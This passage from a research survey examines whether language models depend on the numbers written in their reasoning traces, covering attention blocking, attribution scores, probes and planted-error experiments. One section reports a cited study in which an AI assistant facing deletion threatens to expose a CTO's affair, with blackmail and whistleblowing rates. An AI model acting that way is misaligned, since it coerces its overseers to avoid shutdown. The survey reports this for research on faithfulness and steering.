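In the counting task, the written list only has to be totalled. In long addition each column may need a digit carried over from the column before, so a model that relies on its trace should suffer if it can't see the carry. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of its training. Dalton compared three of them:

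- **SFT**, after training on example answers.
- **DPO**, after further training on which of two answers is better.
- **Full**, the finished model, after reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check.

Take 1358 + 2467. A typical trace works out 8 + 7 = 15 and carries 1, then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 and carries 1, then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and ends with 3825. Dalton divided such traces into spans, each a heading, a bullet point or a sentence, and fed them to the model unchanged. While the model processed the text, Dalton blocked all attention to one span and measured how far the predicted probabilities of later tokens shifted:

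D = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), over all possible next tokens v,

where P is the probability without blocking and Q the probability with it. D is zero if blocking changes nothing. A span's importance is the average D over the tokens of the answer or over those of the later span that it affects most, whichever is larger.

Dalton measured this for 5,598 spans in 202 traces that SFT and Full wrote for 101 sums of four- and six-digit numbers. Spans that add a carry to a column or split a number into its digits scored higher in DPO and Full than in SFT. Formatting and restatements of the problem scored low in all three. A high score means that a span affects something later, but not that it helps the model do better. DPO had high scores, yet writing out its steps didn't improve its accuracy.

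#### One span or two

In a second test, on 51 four-digit problems, Dalton let the models write the rest of the trace themselves. All three versions continued from the same partial trace, written by Full, and could not attend to the blocked span at any point. Dalton counted how often the digit in the affected column changed in answers that would otherwise have been right.

Blocking the line that uses the carry, such as 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, changed the digit only slightly more often than blocking a random line. The line before it still gives the carry, and the question still gives the 3 and the 4, so a model could redo the sum. Dalton then also blocked the line that produces the carry, which disrupted Full clearly more than blocking two random lines did. In SFT the effect was smaller relative to the uncertainty, and Dalton found no reliable difference between the two versions.

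Full seems to depend on having the carry in writing at least once, although the first result alone could suggest that it doesn't need its written steps. With both lines blocked, a model that can easily recompute would work out 5 + 6 + 1 again and continue as before, but Full often failed to do this. Blocking both lines also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

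Dalton also gave each version traces written by the others before asking for the answer, using 77 problems. All three did better with traces from Full than with traces from SFT or DPO, and they did about equally well when given the same trace, so the quality of the steps mattered more than which version read them. As Dalton notes, a model might have calculated from those steps, checked them, or copied the answer from them.

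Dalton also swapped hidden states within 64 pairs of sums in which a column receives a carry in one sum but not in the other. The swap covered the eight tokens just before that column's calculation. The model never gave the answer that the changed carry implied. The carry may be spread over more positions than the patch covered, or the patch may have been at the wrong layer and tokens, so this result doesn't contradict the blocking test.

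### Removing one piece of the text at a time

Dalton's method, like most in this section, needs access to the model's internal states. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, which needs only the probabilities the model gives to a text. It estimates how much each piece of the question and the trace contributes to each later piece.

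It first divides the text into units. For mathematical problems, each sentence of the question is a unit, as is each block of the trace between blank lines. It then assumes a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each unit's value in terms of the units before it. The value here is the average log probability of the unit's tokens:

log P(unit t) = γ(t) + Σ α(s,t) · [question unit s is present] + Σ β(r,t) · [earlier trace unit r is present] + error.

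Each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient β(r,t) is the influence of trace unit r on unit t, and α(s,t) is the influence of question unit s. The term γ(t) is a constant for unit t.

To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT removes one unit, runs the model once over the remaining text and records the new probability of every later unit. It repeats this for each unit and fits the equations to the results. If the pens question has four sentences and the trace has three lines, this takes seven runs, plus one on the complete text. The single run without the line 3 × 12 = 36 shows how removing it affects both the subtraction and the final multiplication. With 10 question units and 100 trace units, 110 such runs cover 5,950 pairs of units.

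#### How well the scores predict the model's behaviour

Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five problem sets (two of mathematics, one of logic puzzles and two of exam questions). For each unit, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with those AttriCoT had ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. A larger area under the curve of these drops means the ranking found units that matter more. The table shows the areas for GSM8K.

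| Method | R1-distilled Llama 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 14B | R1-distilled Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model for a ranking (best result) | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention in one layer (best result) | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

Dalton adapted Thought Anchors, in a version that removes text instead of blocking attention. AttriCoT did better than Thought Anchors in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, with a gain of 3% to 19% on GSM8K. This is partly because AttriCoT and the test both remove units and measure the log probability of the original text, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens.

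The last row is a variant meant to reduce the method's computation by changing only the attention weights. It sets a unit's weights to zero in one layer and skips most of the layers above. Its area was about a third to a half of AttriCoT's, which shows that changing the weights in one layer is a poor substitute for removing the text. It doesn't show that attention weights are useless, because the variant leaves out so much of the network.

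#### What the scores show about mathematical traces

In the trace, a unit's influence on later units fell sharply over the first few steps and then levelled off at a low value. This fits the evidence that models take a value from the most recent line that states it. But it is weak evidence of copying, because nearby units also share wording and subject matter, which makes the original text more probable whether or not the model uses an earlier number.

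Influence was also more concentrated in short traces. The average scores for the distilled Llama and the 14B Qwen model were 0.21 and 0.23 on GSM8K, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 on harder competition problems. The average covers all pairs of units, and a long trace has more pairs that are far apart, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the models rely less on their steps when problems are hard.

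Because AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, it can also give low scores to two lines that state the same value, the problem the True-Thinking Score was designed to address. Wei and colleagues also tried removing some pairs of units, which improved the area only slightly. The equations in that version still add up the effects of single units, so they can't represent cases where a model needs at least one of two lines.

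### When the model goes back to the question

AttriCoT gives one measure of how much a model still uses the question late in a trace. Wei and colleagues divided the average influence of the question's units by the average influence of all earlier units. This ratio started high, fell, and then rose again to a peak between half and four fifths of the way through the trace. The peak came later on harder problems. They suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but say they have yet to confirm this.

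The rise could also come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose the four sentences of a question each have an influence of 0.1 on every step, the last three trace units have an influence of 0.5 each, and all other units have none. With 10 earlier trace units the ratio is about 0.7, and with 50 it is about 2.8, even though the model uses the question just as much, because the distant units with no influence lower the average. A version of the measure that uses sums instead of averages should be less affected by this, and the researchers report that it shows the same pattern less clearly.

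Even a real rise wouldn't show that the model recomputes. In the pens problem, a model that copies the 36 still has to read the 9 and the price of 2 dollars from the question. Most of the lookups in these experiments similarly fetch information that the model hasn't written yet and so couldn't have copied from its own output. The counting models read each record to write it down for the first time, and the addition models need new digits from the question in every column.

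The re-check in the letter-counting trial is different because the model recomputed openly in the trace, returning to letters whose count it had already written. A more specific sign of silent recomputation would be that the model depends on the operands of a value already in the text. Blocking the 3 and the 12 would then change the subtraction even though the 36 was still visible.

Shan and colleagues ran the equivalent test for the final count and found no such dependence. AttriCoT and the carry experiment don't isolate the operands in this way, because AttriCoT removes a whole sentence of the question and the carry experiment kept the question visible throughout. For intermediate steps, the closest evidence is still from Kudo and colleagues, who used patching on single-digit sums and found that changing the equations in the question had little effect once the trace had restated them.

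## Whether the model holds the right value while it repeats the wrong one

If a model reads the planted line 3 × 12 = 38 in its own trace and writes 38 − 9 = 29, either it failed to work out 36 or it worked out 36 and didn't use it. For a product this easy, the second explanation is initially more plausible, because planting the 38 doesn't change the state from which the model would have written 36.

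It is less clear what happens to that 36 afterwards. Later steps may still be able to read it, or it may lose all influence once a different number is in the text. If the right value is still there, correcting the model only requires getting it to use that value, but if it isn't, the model has to calculate better.

Some researchers have looked for the right value in the hidden states. Others have trained probes to detect only that something is wrong, which is a weaker result because an error can be noticeable even without knowing the right value. For example, a person who has forgotten that 9 × 4 is 36 can still see that 9 × 4 = 15 looks wrong.

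### A check that runs before the sum is ready

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, asked four small models whether short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." were valid. They replaced the sum, the final answer or both with a wrong two-digit number. The table shows how often each model both rejected the wrong solution and accepted its correct version.

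| Where the wrong number stood | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| Final answer only | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| The same wrong number in both | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

The four models missed most errors that appeared in both places, but they always gave the right sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

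To find out why, the researchers looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. They estimated how much each connection affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid", then added the most influential ones until these alone reproduced the model's preference to within 1%. This took fewer than 0.1% of the connections.

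In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuit that detects a wrong sum had 245 connections, the circuit that detects a wrong final answer had 53, and the two shared 49. Bertolazzi and colleagues report this overlap as 0.92, the shared fraction of the smaller circuit. The shared connections are 20% of the 249 found in at least one circuit. Because both circuits detect errors, the 0.92 doesn't measure how much checking a sum overlaps with computing one.

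Most of the checking happens in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears. Certain attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, put a lot of weight on the written sum when its digits match those of the final answer, and less when they differ. Because these heads compare two written numbers, a 16 that appears in both places passes the check.

If the next line of a trace repeats a planted 38, that 38 would also pass the check. This may help explain why, in Yee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 recovered much less often from wrong sums that appeared twice than from those that appeared once. However, GPT-4 is a much larger model, and nobody has looked for such heads in it.

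The circuit that computes the sum lies mostly in the higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the right sum only from those layers, which come after the layers that do the checking. For example, if the sum first appears in layer 20, a check in layer 12 can't use it.

Phi-3-mini was the only model in which a probe could also read the right sum fairly well from the middle layers, and the model detected the repeated error more often than the others did. Four models are too few to establish a connection, but the pattern is consistent with one.

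#### Moving the sum to an earlier layer

The researchers then tried to supply the sum in time for the check. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they took the layer-22 state at the first digit of the written sum, where the model has read "5 + 8 = 1" and is about to write 3. They added this state to layer 1 at the second digit, where the text has a wrong 6, so both the computed digit and the written digit were available from the start. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%. The researchers claim this closed the gap, in which case the figure must mean percentage points. Accuracy on errors in the sum alone hardly fell. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3-mini also improved a great deal, but Llama-3.2-3B was an exception.

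This is good evidence that a model can hold the right value and not use it, because the added state came from the model's own processing of the same prompt. It doesn't show that the 3 itself made the difference, since a whole hidden state carries much other information. The sums were also single-digit additions, and the models only had to judge a solution. A model continuing its own trace may not run such a check.

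### Reading the right value behind a wrong answer

On harder sums, the model may get the result wrong before it has written anything to copy. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked whether the hidden states contain the right result even then. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-trained model, pairs of three-digit numbers to add and probed the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the result.

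Gemma got only about 1% of nearly 320,000 such sums wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. The researchers therefore put together 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers, and trained probes to predict the hundreds digit. Probes that fitted a straight line failed, but one that arranged the ten digits around a circle worked about as well as much more flexible probes.

In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the digit Gemma was about to write in about 92% of cases. When they were trained to predict the correct digit instead, they were right in over 90% of cases. Gemma's own digit was wrong in about half of these sums, so a probe that could read only the digit Gemma was about to write would have found the correct one about half the time. The model's internal state must therefore also contain information about the correct digit.

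A probe may produce the right answer even if the model's hidden state doesn't contain it, because the probe may learn to add up copies of the operands. Merin raised this problem about probing for intermediate values. Sun and colleagues checked for it at layer 5, where probes read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, yet the true result became readable only in much deeper layers. They conclude that the probes weren't simply doing the addition, but also that the state probably holds partial, noisy information about the result rather than a clean copy. Their check doesn't fully rule out the problem, because deeper layers may hold the operands in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

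Comparing the two probes gives an error detector. One probe predicts the digit the model is about to write and the other predicts the correct digit, so if the two digits differ, the step is probably wrong. The researchers also trained single probes to predict whether a step is correct. They tested the detectors on bare sums and on addition-only GSM8K problems with new numbers.

| Setting | Accuracy of the best detectors |
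|---|---|
| Bare additions | Over 90% |
| Solution steps in a fixed format | 80–90% |
| The same steps, with detectors trained only on bare additions | About 85% |
| Steps in the model's own wording | 72% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Detectors trained on bare additions did almost as well on solution steps as detectors trained on those steps, so Gemma seems to represent sums similarly in both settings. The lower figure for free wording is more relevant to ordinary traces.

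#### Asking for the sum again

If Gemma already held the right result, it should often give that result when asked to redo the step. When a detector flagged a step in a GSM8K solution, the researchers added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. This corrected at most 21 (12%) of the 178 flagged steps that were wrong. The 22 steps flagged by mistake did not change, except for one under the most forceful wording.

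The model rarely turned the readable information into a right answer. However, the wrong result was still in the text just above the new attempt, so some failures may be copies of it and others may be repeated miscalculations. The correction rate doesn't separate the two.

#### A wrong word when the right one is in the text

In the opposite kind of failure, the text contains the right value but the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural hallucination. One of the paper's prompts sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word, "banana", twelve times.

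With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B usually answered incorrectly. About two thirds of its errors were wrong words from the set of roughly 50 candidates, and the rest were other tokens, such as punctuation. When it chose a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer's state identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a probe on a middle layer and about 2% for a random guess among the candidates. The final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In a second task, where the prompt gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first, its accuracy was 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512.

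The 2% chance rate makes the probe's success look more striking than it is. The prompt contains only a few of the 50 candidate words, so a probe that detected which words had appeared would be choosing among far fewer. The model also picks its next word from the final layer's state, so the right word may have been its second choice. That would be less surprising than the model settling on one answer and giving another.

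Karim and colleagues also patched parts of the network from runs with harmless filler into runs that failed. In all three models they tested, some late attention layers partly restored the preference for the right word, while some feed-forward blocks in the last few layers reduced it. The competition between the two words therefore seems to continue almost to the end of the network.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, which shows how readily the model copies a nearby value. The researchers planned control runs that restate the wrong value but report only the runs with the right one, so their results don't show whether the model would copy a nearby wrong value as readily.

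These experiments resemble copying from a trace, but the prompt supplied the values and the model never calculated them. The failure also depended heavily on the model. Gemma-2-2B answered 99.5% of the KEY1 questions correctly at the distance where Qwen2.5-3B mostly failed.

### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solve competition maths problems step by step, without planting any errors. They then used a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each trace to predict whether the answer was wrong.

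They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that the probe classifies 95% of traces correctly.

The 0.95 comes from Qwen2.5-3B. The nine models scored between 0.67 and 0.98, and five scored above 0.9. The researchers measured these scores on the same 100 problems they used to choose the best layer for each model. They report results on 200 new problems for only five models. On those problems, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 0.95, but Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

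On a smaller set of traces from Qwen2.5-3B, the signal appeared early. A probe that read the state after the first step reached 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 for the whole trace, while a classifier that received only the words of that step reached 0.59. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. They conclude that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them.

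#### Hard problems

Question difficulty is a simpler explanation for the early signal. After the first step, the hidden state still encodes the question, and a hard question makes a wrong answer more likely even before the model has made a mistake. A classifier that uses the words of the first step would probably miss much of this difficulty, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.59 doesn't measure concealment. A probe on the question alone would be a better baseline.

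To control for difficulty, the researchers had models solve each of 50 problems five times and compared error scores for right and wrong traces on the same problem. The last column of the table gives the difference in standard deviations.

| Model | Problems with both right and wrong traces | Average score, right traces | Average score, wrong traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
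| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

For three of the models, wrong traces had clearly higher scores, so the probe picks up something beyond the difficulty of the problem. But if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, differences of 0.55 to 0.69 correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.69. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model it was reversed, at −0.30 on 14 problems. Therefore, most of the 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B probably comes from differences between problems.

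The probes also transferred poorly to another subject. When Yuan and colleagues trained them on maths and tested them on a set of commonsense questions, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance. If the probes had detected a general signal of error, they should have transferred better.

#### Unusual numbers in the context

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) controlled for difficulty by using a correct and a wrong version of each problem. They split arithmetic problems into two to four linked questions, one per turn, and made the wrong version by replacing an earlier answer with an incorrect one. The error was a result off by one, the wrong operation, the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, or a percentage taken from the wrong base (such as 70% instead of 30%). A probe then predicted from the model's state at the end of the next question whether the context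 contained an error.

The probe detected whether an error was present with an AUROC above 0.98 for all four models, one of which was tested both with and without long reasoning. Among the problems with a planted error, however, it couldn't predict which ones would end in a wrong answer because of the error (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The signal that an error is present therefore doesn't seem to determine whether the model follows the error.

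This negative result is based on few cases. The models solved only 13% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, and the published percentages for one model are consistent with a test set of 86 problems. If the other models had the same test set, planted errors could have turned at most about 27 of each model's answers from right to wrong.

The high detection score may come largely from the appearance of the text. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the average of all the token vectors before the first layer already reached about 0.91, and that average reflects only which tokens the text contains. Probes on the last token alone started at 0.5, as they must when that token is the same in both versions, but gained about 0.4 after one layer. One layer is enough to collect information about the numbers in the text but leaves little room to redo a calculation.

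Goel and colleagues argue against this explanation by training the probe on four of the five error types and testing it on the fifth. The AUROC was at least 0.92 for every held-out type, including results that were off by one, which shouldn't look odd by themselves. However, the problems took their prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists. If the correct results were mostly round numbers, an extra 1 could stand out without the model recalculating anything. Problems with arbitrary numbers would test this.

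### Trying to use the signal

If a model detects an error but does not correct it, strengthening the error signal or prompting the model to act on it should produce more right answers. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the probe's error direction while the model writes | −6 to +3 points | 0 to +4 points |
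| Write 12 traces and keep the one with the lowest error score | 62% right | 70% right |
| For comparison, keep the most common of the 12 answers | 75% right | 75% right |
| Ask the model to revise every answer | −3 points | −3 points |
| Ask it to revise only the wrong answers | +1 point | +1 point |
| Put states from a right trace into a new attempt | From 65% to 35% right | 33% right, unchanged |
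| Mix the two sets of states equally | From 65% to 0% right | From 33% to 7% right |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects how the calculation is going but doesn't influence it. Jia and Mu tried steering along a probe's direction and failed to change outcomes, which fits this conclusion.

The patching results only weakly support the conclusion. The right trace and the new attempt contain different text, so their states are incompatible, and mixing them broke the model's output completely. That would happen whether or not the error signal influenced the answer. In one variant, subtracting the error direction even raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though these percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers.

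The attempts at revision are better evidence of whether the model holds the right answer. Even when the researchers asked for a revision only after wrong answers, accuracy rose by just one point. If the models had already worked out the right answers, revision should have recovered more of them. This suggests that most of these problems were too hard for the models, although they could still copy the old solution, as with Gemma's repeated sums.

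Goel and colleagues had similar trouble, and their results depended on the type of error. In one method, the model rewrote its previous answer before continuing whenever the probe signalled an error. On Qwen2.5-3B, this corrected seven answers and spoiled one among 16 problems with wrong units, but corrected two and spoiled four among 11 with wrong percentages. Across all 65 problems, it corrected 21 answers and spoiled 16. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score from the probe corrected four and spoiled one. Telling the model to recheck changed nothing.

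Rewriting the previous answer also reduced how often the probe signalled an error, from 96% to 100% of the altered problems down to 32% to 39%, without a corresponding rise in accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal isn't the direct cause of the wrong answers. But the models failed most of these problems even without a planted error, so removing the planted value could correct only a few of the answers.

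The evidence that a model holds the right value but doesn't use it is therefore strongest for sums it can do easily. For long solutions, the difficulty of the problem explains much of what the probes detect, and none of the attempted repairs showed that the model held the right answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' intervention could show whether a model holds the right value after an error is planted, if researchers applied it while the model continues its own trace. In the pens problem, a model that reads one digit at a time is about to write 6 when it reaches the 3 of the planted 38. A researcher could take the high-layer state at that 3, add it to an early layer at the 8, and let the model write the next line. If the model wrote 36 − 9 = 27, it would have held a usable 36 that normally arrives too late to be used. A vague signal that something was wrong might make the model hesitate or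 start again, but would be unlikely to produce exactly that line.

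## How far planted errors can be trusted as evidence about ordinary generation

Planted errors test how a model responds to a wrong value that someone else put in its trace. In ordinary use, the model makes its own errors, mostly on problems it finds hard. A model that follows 60% of planted errors may therefore follow a larger or smaller share of its own.

### Keeping only the problems a model solved

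Gao, Yee and colleagues, von Recum and colleagues, and Jia and Mu all planted errors only in problems that the model had already solved. They did this because a wrong answer to the pens problem after the edit is no evidence that the model followed the edit if it would have got the problem wrong anyway. But the filter also removes the problems that are hardest for the model, and the model may treat written values differently on those.

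Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate how much such a filter changes a follow rate. Let A be 1 if the model follows the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if it solved the unedited problem and 0 if it didn't. Writing E for an average over all problems, the follow rate on solved problems is E[AC] / E[C], and the follow rate on all problems is E[A]. The difference between them is

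gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

P(C = 1) is the share of problems the model solved. The covariance, Cov(A, C) = E[AC] − E[A] · E[C], is positive if the model follows edits more often on problems it solved and negative if it follows them less often. The formula is algebra, so it holds whatever causes the link between A and C.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces, of which 80 are correct. It follows the edit in 64 of the 80 correct traces and in 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Its follow rate is therefore 80% on the correct traces and 72% on all 100, a difference of 8 points. The formula gives the same difference, since the covariance is 0.64 − 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.064, and 0.064 / 0.80 = 0.08.

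The gap also equals the share of unsolved problems multiplied by the difference between the two follow rates, here 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.40), so it can't exceed the share of problems the filter removes. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma-2-9B solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems and 57.9% of the BBH questions. Dropping the unsolved ones could therefore shift its follow rate by at most 13.5 points on GSM8K but by up to 42 points on BBH. The filter matters most on hard tasks, where planted errors also had the most effect.

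Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace when the experimenter knows the right answer to the edited version. In such a known-target test, the experimenter can look for 58 whether or not the model would have reached 54 without the edit. Jia and Mu could not have dropped their filter, because they counted any wrong answer as error propagation.

#### A gap of 7.4 points on arithmetic

Pan and Pan measured the gap on problems made of linked whole-number operations. Each model solved the original problem and, separately, a version in which one line had a new value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)". A program calculated the right answer to each version, and a model counted as following the edit if its answer exactly matched the one for the edited version.

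| Model | Problems | Solved | Follow rate, all problems | Follow rate, solved problems | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

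The gap was larger for the two models that solved only about half of the problems. Two other models solved every problem, so their gap was zero by definition.

To measure how much of the gap comes from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped GLM-5.3's problems by the number of operations an edit could change. With one such operation, the model solved 75% of problems and followed 92% of edits. With seven, it solved 42% and followed 32%. The filter keeps more of the short problems, which raises the follow rate. These differences between the groups account for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

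The other 4.2 points come from within the groups, because GLM-5.3 also tended to follow edits more often on solved problems than on unsolved ones of the same length. Pan and Pan don't explain this part. The number of operations is a crude measure of difficulty, and a better one might account for more of it. Problems with 11 operations had a follow rate of 55%, compared with 38% for problems with three. Pan and Pan also grouped the problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, but that explained only 26.6% of the gap. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of operations explained 21.9%, but the uncertainty ranges from none of the gap to all of it.

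#### Whether the gap has the same sign for planted errors

These experiments changed a value in the problem, not in the model's own trace. To follow the edit, the model had to solve a second problem of much the same kind, and GLM-5.3 did about equally well on both versions. A model that can do a given kind of sum will tend to get both versions right, so we would expect a positive gap even if the model never copied anything it had written.

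When an error is planted in a model's own trace, the model could follow it less often on the problems it solved than on all problems. Jia and Mu's results suggest that models correct planted errors most often on easy problems, where recomputing takes little computation. Suppose a model follows the error in 32 of 80 solved problems and 16 of 20 unsolved ones. Its follow rate is then 40% on the solved problems and 48% on all of them, so testing only solved problems makes the model look less dependent on its trace than it is.

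Scoring only the final answer would miss some copying on problems the model fails to solve. A model that misunderstands the pens problem might copy the planted 38 but add 9 instead of subtracting it, and so reach neither 58 nor 54. Checking whether the next line uses 38 as an operand would catch such cases.

Pan and Pan also calculate that the filter could reverse the ranking of two models. In their example, one model relies on its steps for 45% of problems and the other for 70%, but after the filter their scores are 50% and 31%. The reversal depends on the extreme assumption that a model relying on its steps almost never gets the right answer unless it also has a shortcut that bypasses them. In this example, the second model would solve only about 2.5% of the problems. When Pan and Pan assumed that relying on the steps without a shortcut works one time in five, only 6 of 39,999 simulated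 comparisons were reversals. A simplified version of their theory also predicts gaps 6 to 12 times larger than the measured ones, so the reversal is possible in theory but has little practical support.

### Text the model would not have written

Experimenters usually write the planted error themselves or have another model write it. In their position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the model being tested might hardly ever produce the altered trace itself. The model may then react unpredictably for reasons unrelated to whether it uses the altered step.

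Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much it matters whether the model could plausibly have written the edited text at that point. They call such edits on-policy and others off-policy. Replacing a sentence with one the model samples from the same starting point is on-policy, while inserting a handwritten sentence is usually off-policy.

Macar and colleagues used scenarios in which a model has to decide what to do. In one, an AI assistant at a consulting firm learns from company emails that the chief technology officer will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. They took traces that led to such threats and tried to discourage the threats by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested other options. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model,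 or taken from a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy condition, they sampled many sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they removed the behaviour completely. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the edit:

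| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but the handwritten ones hardly affected the final decision. The models probably returned to their original plan later in the trace.

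Some of the advantage of resampling may come from the content of the sentences. Macar and colleagues matched them by general meaning, using a program that measures sentence similarity. A doubt the model wrote for this exact situation could be more specific, and so more persuasive, than a handwritten one with a similar score.

#### What carries over to numbers

The main experiments in *Thought Branches* concern decisions, where a model can easily ignore a sentence of doubt because no later sentence depends on it. A written number is harder to ignore when the next step uses it, so off-policy numbers can have large effects, as they did on the small Qwen model that Zhu, Wang and Sui trained on multiplication.

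Planted errors probably make recovery look easier than it is after a model's own errors, because they are often far off-policy. A model that can multiply 3 by 12 would almost never write 38, so when 38 is planted, the model's state at the equals sign still favours 36. When the model makes the mistake itself, that state must have given the wrong number a reasonable probability, so the model has less of a right value to fall back on. Some of the right value may still survive, since probes found the right digit in Gemma's activations when its sums were wrong.

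Jia and Mu maintain that the model did not simply ignore their edits as unfamiliar noise. Their high rates of wrong answers on multistep arithmetic support this, but without a known target they can't rule out that the noise confused the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane worry about the opposite bias to the one that concerns Macar and colleagues, because in their lookup chains text edits changed more answers than patching did. The direction of the bias may depend on the task, since a model can easily drop an out-of-place opinion but may have only the out-of-place fact to use in its next step.

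In an on-policy version of the planted-error experiment, the experimenter would sample the same line from the model many times, keep the attempts with a wrong value, and let the model continue from those. This would be slow for sums that the model nearly always gets right. Gemma 2 2B made about one mistake in 100 three-digit additions, so each natural error would take roughly 100 attempts. Problems that a model solves only some of the time are more practical. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, between 13 and 24 of 50 competition problems, depending on the model, produced both right and wrong traces within five attempts. With such problems, the experimenter could also compare right and wrong values on the same question, which avoids most of the selection problem.

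#### Removing a step that the model writes again

Resampling also reveals a problem with deleting steps. If an experimenter removes the line 3 × 12 = 36, the model may write it again two lines later, and the unchanged answer then looks like evidence that the line didn't matter. To measure this, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer reappeared, and they call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They measured the sentence's effect on the outcome only in runs where its content did not reappear.

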